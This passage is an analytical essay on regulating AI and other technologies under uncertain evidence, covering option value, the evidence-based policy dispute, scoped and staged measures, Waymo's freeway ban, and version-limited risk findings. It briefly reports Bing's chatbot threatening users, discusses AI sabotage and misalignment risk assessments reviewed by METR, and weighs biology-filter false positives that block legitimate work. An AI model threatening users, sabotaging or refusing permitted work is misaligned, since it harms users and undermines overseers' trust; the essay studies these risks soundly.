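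Economists call the extra reason to wait "quasi-option value". The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose p is 70% and the wide measure is permanent. Adopting it now is worth 10.4 on average. Waiting a year is worth 9.2 if the regulator learns nothing and 12.2 if it learns the truth. The information is therefore worth 3, which is enough to make waiting the better choice.

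Delay can do permanent damage too. If a year without the warning in hospitals did lasting harm, so that a wide measure adopted in the second year gained only 7, the threshold for a permanent wide measure would fall from 77% to 69%.

These figures assume that the regulator will learn the truth after a year, whatever it does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that the original argument for postponing irreversible decisions relied on it. In practice, what the regulator learns may depend on what it does.

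| What reveals whether the effect carries over | Threshold if the regulator can withdraw the wide measure | Threshold if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| The passage of time, under either measure | 62.5% | 77% |
| Only the limited measure | 77% | 77% |
| Only the wide measure | 45% | 62.5% |

The second row describes a regulator that could have left some hospitals without the warning for comparison, but introduced it everywhere at once. If the warning fails, nobody can tell, so the legal power to withdraw it is useless. In the third row, nobody can learn how hospital staff react to the warning until the staff see it, so a year of the wide measure also serves as an experiment.

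A measure can also be easy to withdraw even though its consequences are hard to reverse. A company that switches off its biology classifiers can switch them back on within minutes, but it can't take back an answer that has already helped someone make a weapon. The right-hand column therefore applies to that proposal.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

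The disagreement became prominent in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on extreme risks from the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of those calling for "evidence-based policy" doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic, and that the phrase implied not addressing such risks until more was known.

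That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

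They wanted evidence to inform policy, but they didn't ask governments to wait for it. They also wanted some policies that would produce evidence, such as transparency requirements for advanced models, incident reporting and perhaps a public registry. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific dangerous capability, to responses chosen in advance. People who disagree about whether a capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

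Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

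Casper and colleagues also argue that industries facing regulation have repeatedly used calls for more evidence to delay it. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it can't show that a particular request is insincere. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. For the most extreme AI risks, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it.

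The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, and are comparable to requiring nutrition labels on food. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

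The two groups therefore agree that governments should collect more information now, and that weak evidence may be a reason to delay heavy restrictions. Casper and colleagues call the other group's milestones too vague to act on, and criticise the group for not disclosing that five of its seventeen members had ties to AI companies. Readers deserved to know about those ties, but the ties don't show that the group's argument is wrong, and several of its proposals would impose duties on such companies.

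Researchers disagree over how much evidence a process rule needs. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues object that no solid evidence supports the chosen thresholds and call for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues reply that if the rule only requires registration, a badly chosen threshold means some unnecessary paperwork, which is trivial compared with the risks. They are right about registration, because the possible loss is so small. Their reply is weaker for some of their other aims. For example, they would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. This is also a process rule, but it could cause a company to lose a lawsuit.

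A deeper disagreement concerns large harms that nobody has observed. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. In the worked example, a permanent wide measure that might gain 100 a year is worth adopting if p is above about 17%. So being "highly committal" doesn't by itself justify holding a measure to a high standard of proof. But anyone can lower the threshold by claiming a larger possible gain, so the figure of 100 needs its own evidence.

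*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reasonably counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, alongside harms that have already occurred. A government that follows this standard can act on a harm that has not yet occurred, provided someone has shown how it could happen and tested at least some of the steps. Manski calls relying on indefensible assumptions "wishful extrapolation", and the term applies equally to unsupported claims of catastrophe and of safety.

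### The evidence that reaches regulators

Both groups assume that evidence reaches the people who write the rules. US federal agencies publish proposals and requests for information, and anyone can comment on them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies.

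The researchers did not find that businesses relied on their own research more than other commenters did, although they had expected this. Nor did they find businesses overwhelming regulators with technical material, which previous work had warned might happen. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and only individuals cited fewer. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which cited websites most often.

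More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 commenters made about 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. A regulator who sees the same finding in five comments should check how many separate studies support it.

Preprints, papers that haven't yet been peer-reviewed, made up 41.9% of citations to research. That is normal in such a fast-moving field, and the share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter. About 44% of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and that figure will probably grow as the newer ones are published.

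Tran and colleagues conclude that the low number of citations from businesses conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. This goes further than their data, because they didn't check whether the same companies had made those calls, and a company can describe its own tests in detail without citing anything. They also couldn't measure whether the citations influenced regulators, whom companies can influence in other ways, such as lobbying. Nor can the study show whether companies disclose results selectively, since a test result that a company keeps to itself won't appear in anybody's comment, so regulators have to ask for it.

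### Questions to answer in writing

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that institutions write down the case for relying on an AI system, and sets out how an assessor should respond. If the central claim is unclear, the institution should reword or withdraw it. If the claim is clear but the evidence is too weak, the institution should gather more, narrow the use or delay it. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor should permit only that use. If new evidence contradicts the claim, the institution should suspend the use and reconsider past decisions.

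The proposal concerns systems that make judgments about people, such as hiring tools, but the same responses suit any measure that goes beyond its evidence. The proposal acknowledges that it is untested and that a completed form guarantees nothing. The answers below are for the regulator deciding whether to extend the office warning to hospitals. They are specific enough for an outsider to dispute, which is the main reason to write them down before the decision.

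| Question | The regulator's answer |
|---|---|
| What has to be true outside the study, and for whom? | Hospital staff who see the warning pass on fewer wrong figures. |
| Which part of this has evidence, and which part is an assumption? | The trial showed the effect in offices. Nobody has shown that ward staff have time to check. |
| What would each mistake cost compared with the best smaller measure, and who would pay? | Extending the warning wrongly costs 10, and failing to extend it costs 6. Patients bear most of both. |
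| What chance of success would justify going further, and is the real chance higher? | It has to exceed 62.5%. After a small pilot on six wards, most advisers say about 50%, so the rule covers only offices for now. |
| Would another credible view change the decision? | Yes. One adviser says 70%, so the regulator is paying for a larger pilot. |
| Who could withdraw the wider measure, how quickly, and what damage would remain? | The regulator could withdraw it within a month, but staff may have stopped checking figures that carry no warning. |
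| What result, by what date, would change the decision? | The regulator will extend the rule if wrong figures fall by at least a tenth on the pilot wards by December 2027. |
| Who supplied the evidence, and what might they have left out? | The company that sells the assistant ran the trial. The regulator has asked for its unpublished tests. |
| Who answers for the decision, and how can people challenge it? | A named official publishes the reasons and reviews complaints from staff and patients. |

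## Limiting a measure to the cases the evidence covers

A regulator who can't justify a measure for everyone can often justify it for a smaller group, and the narrower measure sometimes does more good. In the smaller warning trial, the warning reduced errors among novices and seemed to increase them among experienced users. Requiring it for every adult would lower the error rate across all users, including minors who wouldn't see it, by 1.2 percentage points, as calculated earlier. Adult novices make up 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5% of all users, so requiring the warning only for them would lower the rate by 0.225 × 10 = 2.25 points.

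Companies would have to tell novices from experienced users, and they would sometimes get it wrong. Warning every experienced adult adds 1.05 points to the error rate. If a company sorts 80% of each group correctly and warns only those it classes as novices, the error rate falls by 0.8 × 2.25 − 0.2 × 1.05 = 1.59 points, which is better than warning all adults. If it sorts fewer than about 68% correctly, it should warn all adults.

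The trial supports the narrow rule's warning for novices much better than its exclusion of experienced users. For novices, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to −4 points. For the 200 experienced users, it runs from about −6 to +10, so it is unclear whether the warning harms them. Leaving them without it keeps the existing practice until there is good evidence for changing it.

### Keeping the existing rule where data are missing

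*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a formal method. It starts from the problem that many public rules give one treatment to everyone above a fixed cutoff and another to everyone below it. The records therefore contain no overlap between the two groups, and nobody can observe what a different cutoff would have done.

The method divides people into those whom a new rule would treat as the existing rule does and those whom it would treat differently. For the first group, the records contain the results. For the second, the analyst assumes limits on how good or bad the results could be, then calculates the worst result within those limits. The analyst then chooses the rule with the best worst-case result. Because the existing rule is a candidate and its results are known, a new rule replaces it only if it does better even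 in the worst case.

Suppose a company already shows the warning to every account with a past-error score of 50 or more, and to nobody else. In a month, 8% of users who score 50 to 59 pass on a wrong figure, compared with 12% of those who score 40 to 49 and 10% of those who score 30 to 39. The company assumes that error rates with the warning differ by at most 3 points between neighbouring groups. With the warning, the 40-to-49 group would then have a rate of at most 11%, below the current 12%, so the company can extend the warning to them. The rate in the 30-to-39 group could be as high as 14%, above the current 10%, so the company doesn't extend the warning to them. If the company allowed a difference of 5 points, it couldn't extend the warning to anyone else.

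If the assumption is correct and the data are plentiful, the new rule can't do worse on average than the old one, but it may do much less good than the best possible rule. In one numerical illustration by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the safe rule improves results by 2.5%, while a rule chosen with full knowledge would improve them by 4.2%. The method is more cautious than minimax regret because it compares each rule only with existing practice and doesn't count missed gains.

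They applied the method to decisions about release before trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there receive a risk assessment that adds up points for factors such as a current violent charge and earlier convictions. Anyone with 4 or more points is flagged as having a raised risk of new violent crime. In a trial with a single judge, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, and the judge saw it in 948 of 1,891 cases. They didn't randomise the flag itself, so the trial had no cases in which the judge saw a flag for somebody with 3 points.

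Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that effects change from one point total to the next by at most three times the largest jump they had seen. Among people without a flag, the estimated effect hardly varied with the number of points, so they could extend that estimate to people with slightly more points. Among people with a flag, the estimated effect jumped between 5 and 6 points, so the effect of flagging someone with 3 points could be almost anything. The data could therefore support flagging fewer people but not more.

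The recommended cutoff depends on how bad a violent crime is compared with a flag, which may lead to detention. If the crime is between 1 and 11 times as bad as the flag, the safe rule raises the cutoff from 4 to 6, and the number of flags falls by 95%. At 11 times or more, the cutoff stays at 4. Many people would consider a violent crime far more than 11 times as bad as a flag, and for them the study supports no change. The researchers also looked for a better rule for recommending cash bail, but the data were too noisy to justify one. Only 109 of the 1,891 cases involved a new violent crime.

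"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers used an 80% confidence level, which tolerates more risk of a bad change than the usual 95%, and another judge might respond to flags differently. More importantly, the method protects people only against rules worse than the present one, so if the present rule is harmful and data are scarce, the harm continues. The earlier calculation, with patients' lives at stake, favoured acting at a probability of only 9%, so a regulator should be wary of leaving hospitals without the warning on these grounds.

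### Changing a model only on certain requests

A developer can similarly limit a change to a model by applying it only to some requests. The company that wants its assistant to hedge doubtful figures has tested a steering vector on office questions. Ordinary steering would apply the vector to every request, including poems and translations.

Conditional steering checks each request before changing the model's activations. The developer collects requests that should trigger the change and others that shouldn't, and finds a direction in the activations that separates them. For each new request, the software measures how closely the model's activations match that direction, and adds the steering vector only if the match is above a threshold.

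Activation capping works without a separate check. The developer measures how far activations usually go along some direction and sets a limit near the end of that range. If the limit is 5, an activation of 3 stays at 3 and one of 9 is reduced to 5. Most ordinary requests never reach the limit, so the cap doesn't affect them. But the range comes from the requests the developer measured, and an unusual, harmless request, such as one for a villain's speech in a play, may also exceed the limit.

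Developers can use an edit-scope classifier to limit where an edit to a model's knowledge applies. Suppose the edit replaces the name of a firm's director. The classifier compares each request with a stored description of the edit. If they match, a small second model answers with the new name. Otherwise, the original model answers. The classifier should match "Who runs the firm?" but not "Who founded the firm?" Indirect requests are harder to classify. For example, a letter to the head of the firm needs the new name, even if the user who requests it doesn't ask who the director is.

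All these methods depend on a gate, whether a separate classifier or a simple limit, and even a fairly accurate gate can be wrong most of the times it opens. Suppose 2% of 100,000 requests are in scope and the gate opens for 90% of them, or 1,800. If it also opens for 5% of the other 98,000, or 4,900, then 73% of the requests it opens for are out of scope.

| Gate and traffic, per 100,000 requests | Correct activations | False activations | Share of activations outside scope |
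|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, 2% in scope | 2,000 | 98,000 | 98% |
| 5% false alarms, 2% in scope | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% |
| 0.5% false alarms, 2% in scope | 1,800 | 490 | 21% |
| 0.5% false alarms, 0.2% in scope | 180 | 499 | 73% |

The last row shows a problem of external validity. The gate has the same error rates as in the row above, but it runs on a product where users rarely ask about figures, so most of its activations are again mistakes. A developer who tests the gate on examples that are half in scope and half outside won't see this unless they weight the error rates by the actual mix of requests.

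How much mistakes matter depends on what the measure does when triggered. An unnecessary hedge in a poem is a nuisance, but a refusal can stop someone's work. Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard on requests about developing advanced language models. According to Anthropic, the safeguard hands the request to an Opus model when triggered, so someone caught by mistake still gets an answer.

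Developers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the gate's threshold, but the gate then misses more of the requests it should catch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem with its biology filters in a reply that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that very low rates of missed danger mean "significant false positives", despite months of work on the classifiers, and that competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists. For the office assistant, where a missed hedge is rarely dangerous, the company should accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

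A safeguard also has no effect where it isn't switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The gap was probably less dangerous because the chats came from contractors rather than the public. Still, anyone relying on a safeguard should check the logs against its intended coverage, because tests of a filter's accuracy can't show that it was off.

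### Intended use and operating domains

Medical regulators have long used limits like these. The manufacturer of a medical device states its intended use, which covers what the device is for and which patients it is for. The regulator reviews the evidence for that use, so a program for finding tumours in adults' lungs doesn't need evidence about children's bones.

Limiting a product to an intended use works less well when the product can do almost anything. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a medical summit's finding that generative tools can do so many tasks "as to seriously challenge the traditional intended use framework". It also notes that the EU's AI Act treated general chatbots as an example of limited-risk AI, and that people then turned out to be using them as therapists. A limit on intended use restricts what a company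 can sell its product for, but it doesn't stop people from using it for something else.

Even within the intended use, a patient can be unlike anyone in the device's data. Paragon Health Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours market-based health policy, proposes a voluntary check before each use. Software would compare the patient's scan or record with the data the manufacturer used to train and test the device. If the patient is an outlier, the doctor could skip the device, confirm the result another way, or use the result with less confidence. This overlap check for individual patients would catch unusual scans, but it could miss patients who differ in ways the scan doesn't show.

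Driverless cars may drive only in certain places and conditions, known as their operating domain. Until November 2025, Waymo's California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in the south, mainly the city of Los Angeles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then extended it to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

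Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the same month. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reports that a Waymo engineer warned that collisions are more severe at higher speeds and that construction work and police activity can differ on freeways.

Construction zones did become the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026. In June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California but still allowed them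 on city streets.

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven cars across all its driverless miles (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That figure is weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo has offered public driverless rides since 2020 but by November 2026 had offered them on freeways for only about ten months in total. Freeways may make up a larger share of its miles than of its operating time, because the service has grown, but Potter gives no separate freeway result.

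An overall figure can hide a complete lack of benefit on freeways. Suppose 5% of Waymo's miles were on freeways, and that human drivers have injury crashes at the same rate on freeways and city streets. If Waymo were no safer than people on freeways, an 86% reduction in injury crashes on city streets would still produce an 82% reduction overall. The overall figure would be the same if the reduction were 82% on both kinds of road. Human drivers have fewer injury crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so the freeway results would affect the total even less.

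Crash figures also measure the wrong outcome for this decision. The company says that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't appear in an injury-crash rate. The DMV was worried about workers standing in a closed lane, and a car that repeatedly enters that lane may eventually hit someone, even if it hasn't yet.

The DMV's ban on all freeways was broader than the known fault, but a car can reliably detect whether it is on a freeway. Waymo's cars could not have reliably followed a ban limited to freeways with construction work on their own, because they had failed to recognise construction zones. Waymo could have kept them off roads with announced closures, but crews and police also close lanes at short notice. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November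 incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the company's corrections after similar incidents in May.

City streets have roadworks too, and Waymo's cars had made mistakes there, such as passing stopped school buses and driving into flooded streets. The case for still allowing the cars on city streets is that Waymo had much longer experience there and speeds are lower. The DMV had no authority outside its state, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. That was sensible, because a fault in recognising construction zones would probably affect cars wherever they run the same software.

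The ban lasts until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can gather some of this evidence without passengers. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests can show how often a specialist has to intervene. They provide weaker evidence about what an empty car would have done after a mistake, because the test ends when the specialist takes over.

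### Limits by version and date

Limiting a measure to certain places doesn't help when the product changes. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a catastrophe. It extended the finding to later models within a stated "scope of applicability". In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR treats this extension as a claim that needs its own check, and agrees that Claude Opus 4.1 was within the scope.

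One of the three main reasons for the finding was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes. That reason no longer applies once a model becomes reliable at such tasks, even if its training and goals stay the same. A later METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, sets a simpler limit by covering only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It states that its conclusions don't apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

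METR's October 2026 review shows why such limits matter. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of July 15 and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

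If a model's risk is low because its safeguards work, that conclusion might remain true of a stronger model with the same safeguards, but it won't if the risk is low only because the model can't do much. Somebody who cites the conclusion without the reason will probably apply it for too long. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

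METR found a smaller safety margin when it examined a different risk with far more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

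Expiry dates should reflect how fast models improve. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If a finding could reasonably last a year at the old pace, six months would be reasonable now. It is better still to tie expiry to changes in the models as well. A finding could expire at the next major release, when a model outscores the tested one by a set margin, or after six months, whichever comes first.

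Triggers need an exact measure and preferably an outside judge. Anthropic decided in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for AI research. thezvi objected, citing a recent METR estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times. The estimate was for another internal model, but thezvi thought the two models were close enough in ability to make Anthropic's confidence unreasonable. As with the biology threshold, a stated trigger would have left much less to dispute.

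A serious incident should also reopen a finding, even if the model, users and setting haven't changed. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Early checks are especially useful. Tobey and colleagues cite a study of about 1,000 AI medical devices in which many recalls came within a year of clearance, so a first review after two years would have been too late for those devices.

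Comparing versions is easier if the developer keeps the old one available. Paskov and colleagues list saved versions among the remedies their interviewees suggested for human uplift studies. A company could give the office warning to users of both versions in the same month to learn whether the warning had stopped working or the users had changed. After the company deletes the old version, it can compare the new one only with past results.

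The regulator must also decide what happens on the expiry date. When a permission expires, the activity should normally stop until someone supplies new evidence. If a protection expires automatically, people can lose it because no official reviewed it in time. For the office warning, a short extension while the regulator reviews new data would avoid both an accidental lapse and a permanent rule. The extension should have its own end date, because renewal can become a formality.

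### Widening the measure in random order

A measure limited to the cases already studied produces no evidence about other cases. If the regulator requires the warning only for adult novices, after a year it will have records on millions of them but still won't know how minors respond. The researchers in Dane County faced the same problem, since years of applying a fixed cutoff had not shown what a different cutoff would do.

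To learn how the warning affects minors, the regulator has to show it to some of them. About 20% of minors currently pass on a wrong figure in a month, so a randomised test on 2,000 minors, half of whom see the warning, would estimate its effect to within about 3.5 percentage points. The test would be small compared with a national rule, and the regulator would no longer need to assume that minors react somewhat like adults, as the earlier calculation did to give a useful range.

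The regulator could introduce the measure in hospitals in stages. Suppose a pilot has gone well and 60 hospitals will get the warning, 15 every three months. If the regulator chooses the order at random, the hospitals still waiting are a fair comparison group for those that have started. The comparison could be biased if the keenest hospitals go first, because their staff might check figures more carefully even without the warning. Similarly, the utilities that joined Opower's trials early had more responsive customers.

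The regulator should publish the conditions for extending the warning to more hospitals before the first hospital starts. It might continue if wrong figures fall by at least a tenth, pause if the results are unclear, and withdraw the warning if serious errors rise by a fifth. Without such conditions, officials who have already announced a national programme can easily call a poor result encouraging.

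This plan allows only three useful comparisons, because no hospital is still waiting after the fourth stage. Testing each one at the usual 5% level could give up to a 15% chance of finding a benefit by luck at least once. Testing each at about 1.7% keeps that chance to 5%. With only fifteen hospitals, differences between them could also hide a modest effect, so the regulator should adjust for each hospital's earlier error rate.

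A software company can go through the same process much faster, first with 1% of its users, then 5%, then 25%. But the first stage, like a small trial, can easily miss rare harms.

Some cases are too dangerous to include even in a small test. A company can't switch off its biology filters for a random 1% of the public to see what happens. It can test the filters on prepared requests or study volunteers in a supervised laboratory. If those methods leave too much doubt, it should keep the filters on for the public.

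### Problems with narrow measures

When a measure covers only some cases, some companies will arrange to fall outside it. Tobey and colleagues think that some makers of mental health chatbots probably avoid FDA review by describing their products as being for wellness rather than therapy. A regulator can make this harder by defining the measure's scope by how people use a product instead of how the company describes it. If records show that thousands of customers discuss their depression with a wellness bot every night, the company's description shouldn't decide whether the measure applies. The regulator would need usage data, which raises privacy problems, though a company could report totals without handing over conversations.

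Restrictions also move activity elsewhere. Engadget notes that losing the freeways could change Waymo's routes, ride lengths and costs compared with Uber and Lyft. Passengers who stay with Waymo travel on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is much stronger, but perhaps for a longer distance, while those who switch to Uber may return to the freeway with a human driver. The ban's effect on safety depends on how many passengers do each and on how well Waymo's cars handle freeways, so the DMV should check where the trips went before it calls the ban a success.

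A narrow rule usually costs more to run than a broad one. If novices could be identified perfectly, warning only them would reduce errors by 1.05 points more than warning all adults, and that difference has to be worth the cost of identifying them. A small company might reasonably prefer to warn every adult. Paragon Health Institute raises a similar concern about medicine, where large hospital systems can pay experts to judge whether a device suits their patients and rural hospitals often can't. If the law requires an expensive check before each use, rural patients may not get the device.

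The most serious objection to this limit is that studies cover some groups better than others. Researchers study people who are easy to recruit, so a rule that protects only the people in the studies will leave out many who are poor, young, disabled or speak a minority language. If the protection is useful, people who may need it most will get the least from it. Regulators shouldn't extend every measure to these groups without evidence, since a warning, for example, might make some people less careful. But a regulator who excludes a group for lack of data should have to pay for a study by a fixed date. If a study would be unethical or impossible, the regulator should compare the likely harm of wrongly excluding the group with the likely harm of wrongly including it.

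### A model scope clause

The clause below is for the invented office warning and assumes that the trial defined a novice as someone with less than six months' experience of AI assistants. The numbers would differ for another measure, but each paragraph of the clause deals with a way a narrow measure can fail.

> 1. A company must show the warning above any answer that contains figures when an adult with less than six months' experience of AI assistants uses its product for office work, whatever the company calls the product.
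>
> 2. The company must ask new users about their experience and check a random sample of their answers each year. If it correctly classifies fewer than 70% of either experienced or inexperienced users, it must improve its method within three months.
>
> 3. This rule applies to the version of the assistant in the trial, and to later versions whose rate of wrong figures is between half and twice that version's rate. For any other version, the company must keep the warning and repeat the trial within three months of release.
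>
> 4. The company must leave a random 2% of eligible users without the warning and report error rates for users with and without it every three months. It must report any serious harm within a week.
>
> 5. This rule doesn't require the warning for experienced users, minors or hospital staff. By September 30, 2027, the regulator must publish a randomised test on at least 2,000 minors and the first results from hospitals that introduced the warning in random order.
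>
> 6. The regulator will extend the rule to minors or hospital staff if the whole 95% confidence interval from that group's test shows that the warning reduces errors. It will suspend the rule within a month if the reports under paragraph 4 show, by the same standard, that the warning increases errors.
>
> 7. This rule ends on March 31, 2028, unless the regulator renews it on evidence from the previous twelve months. The regulator may extend it once, for three months, to finish a review.
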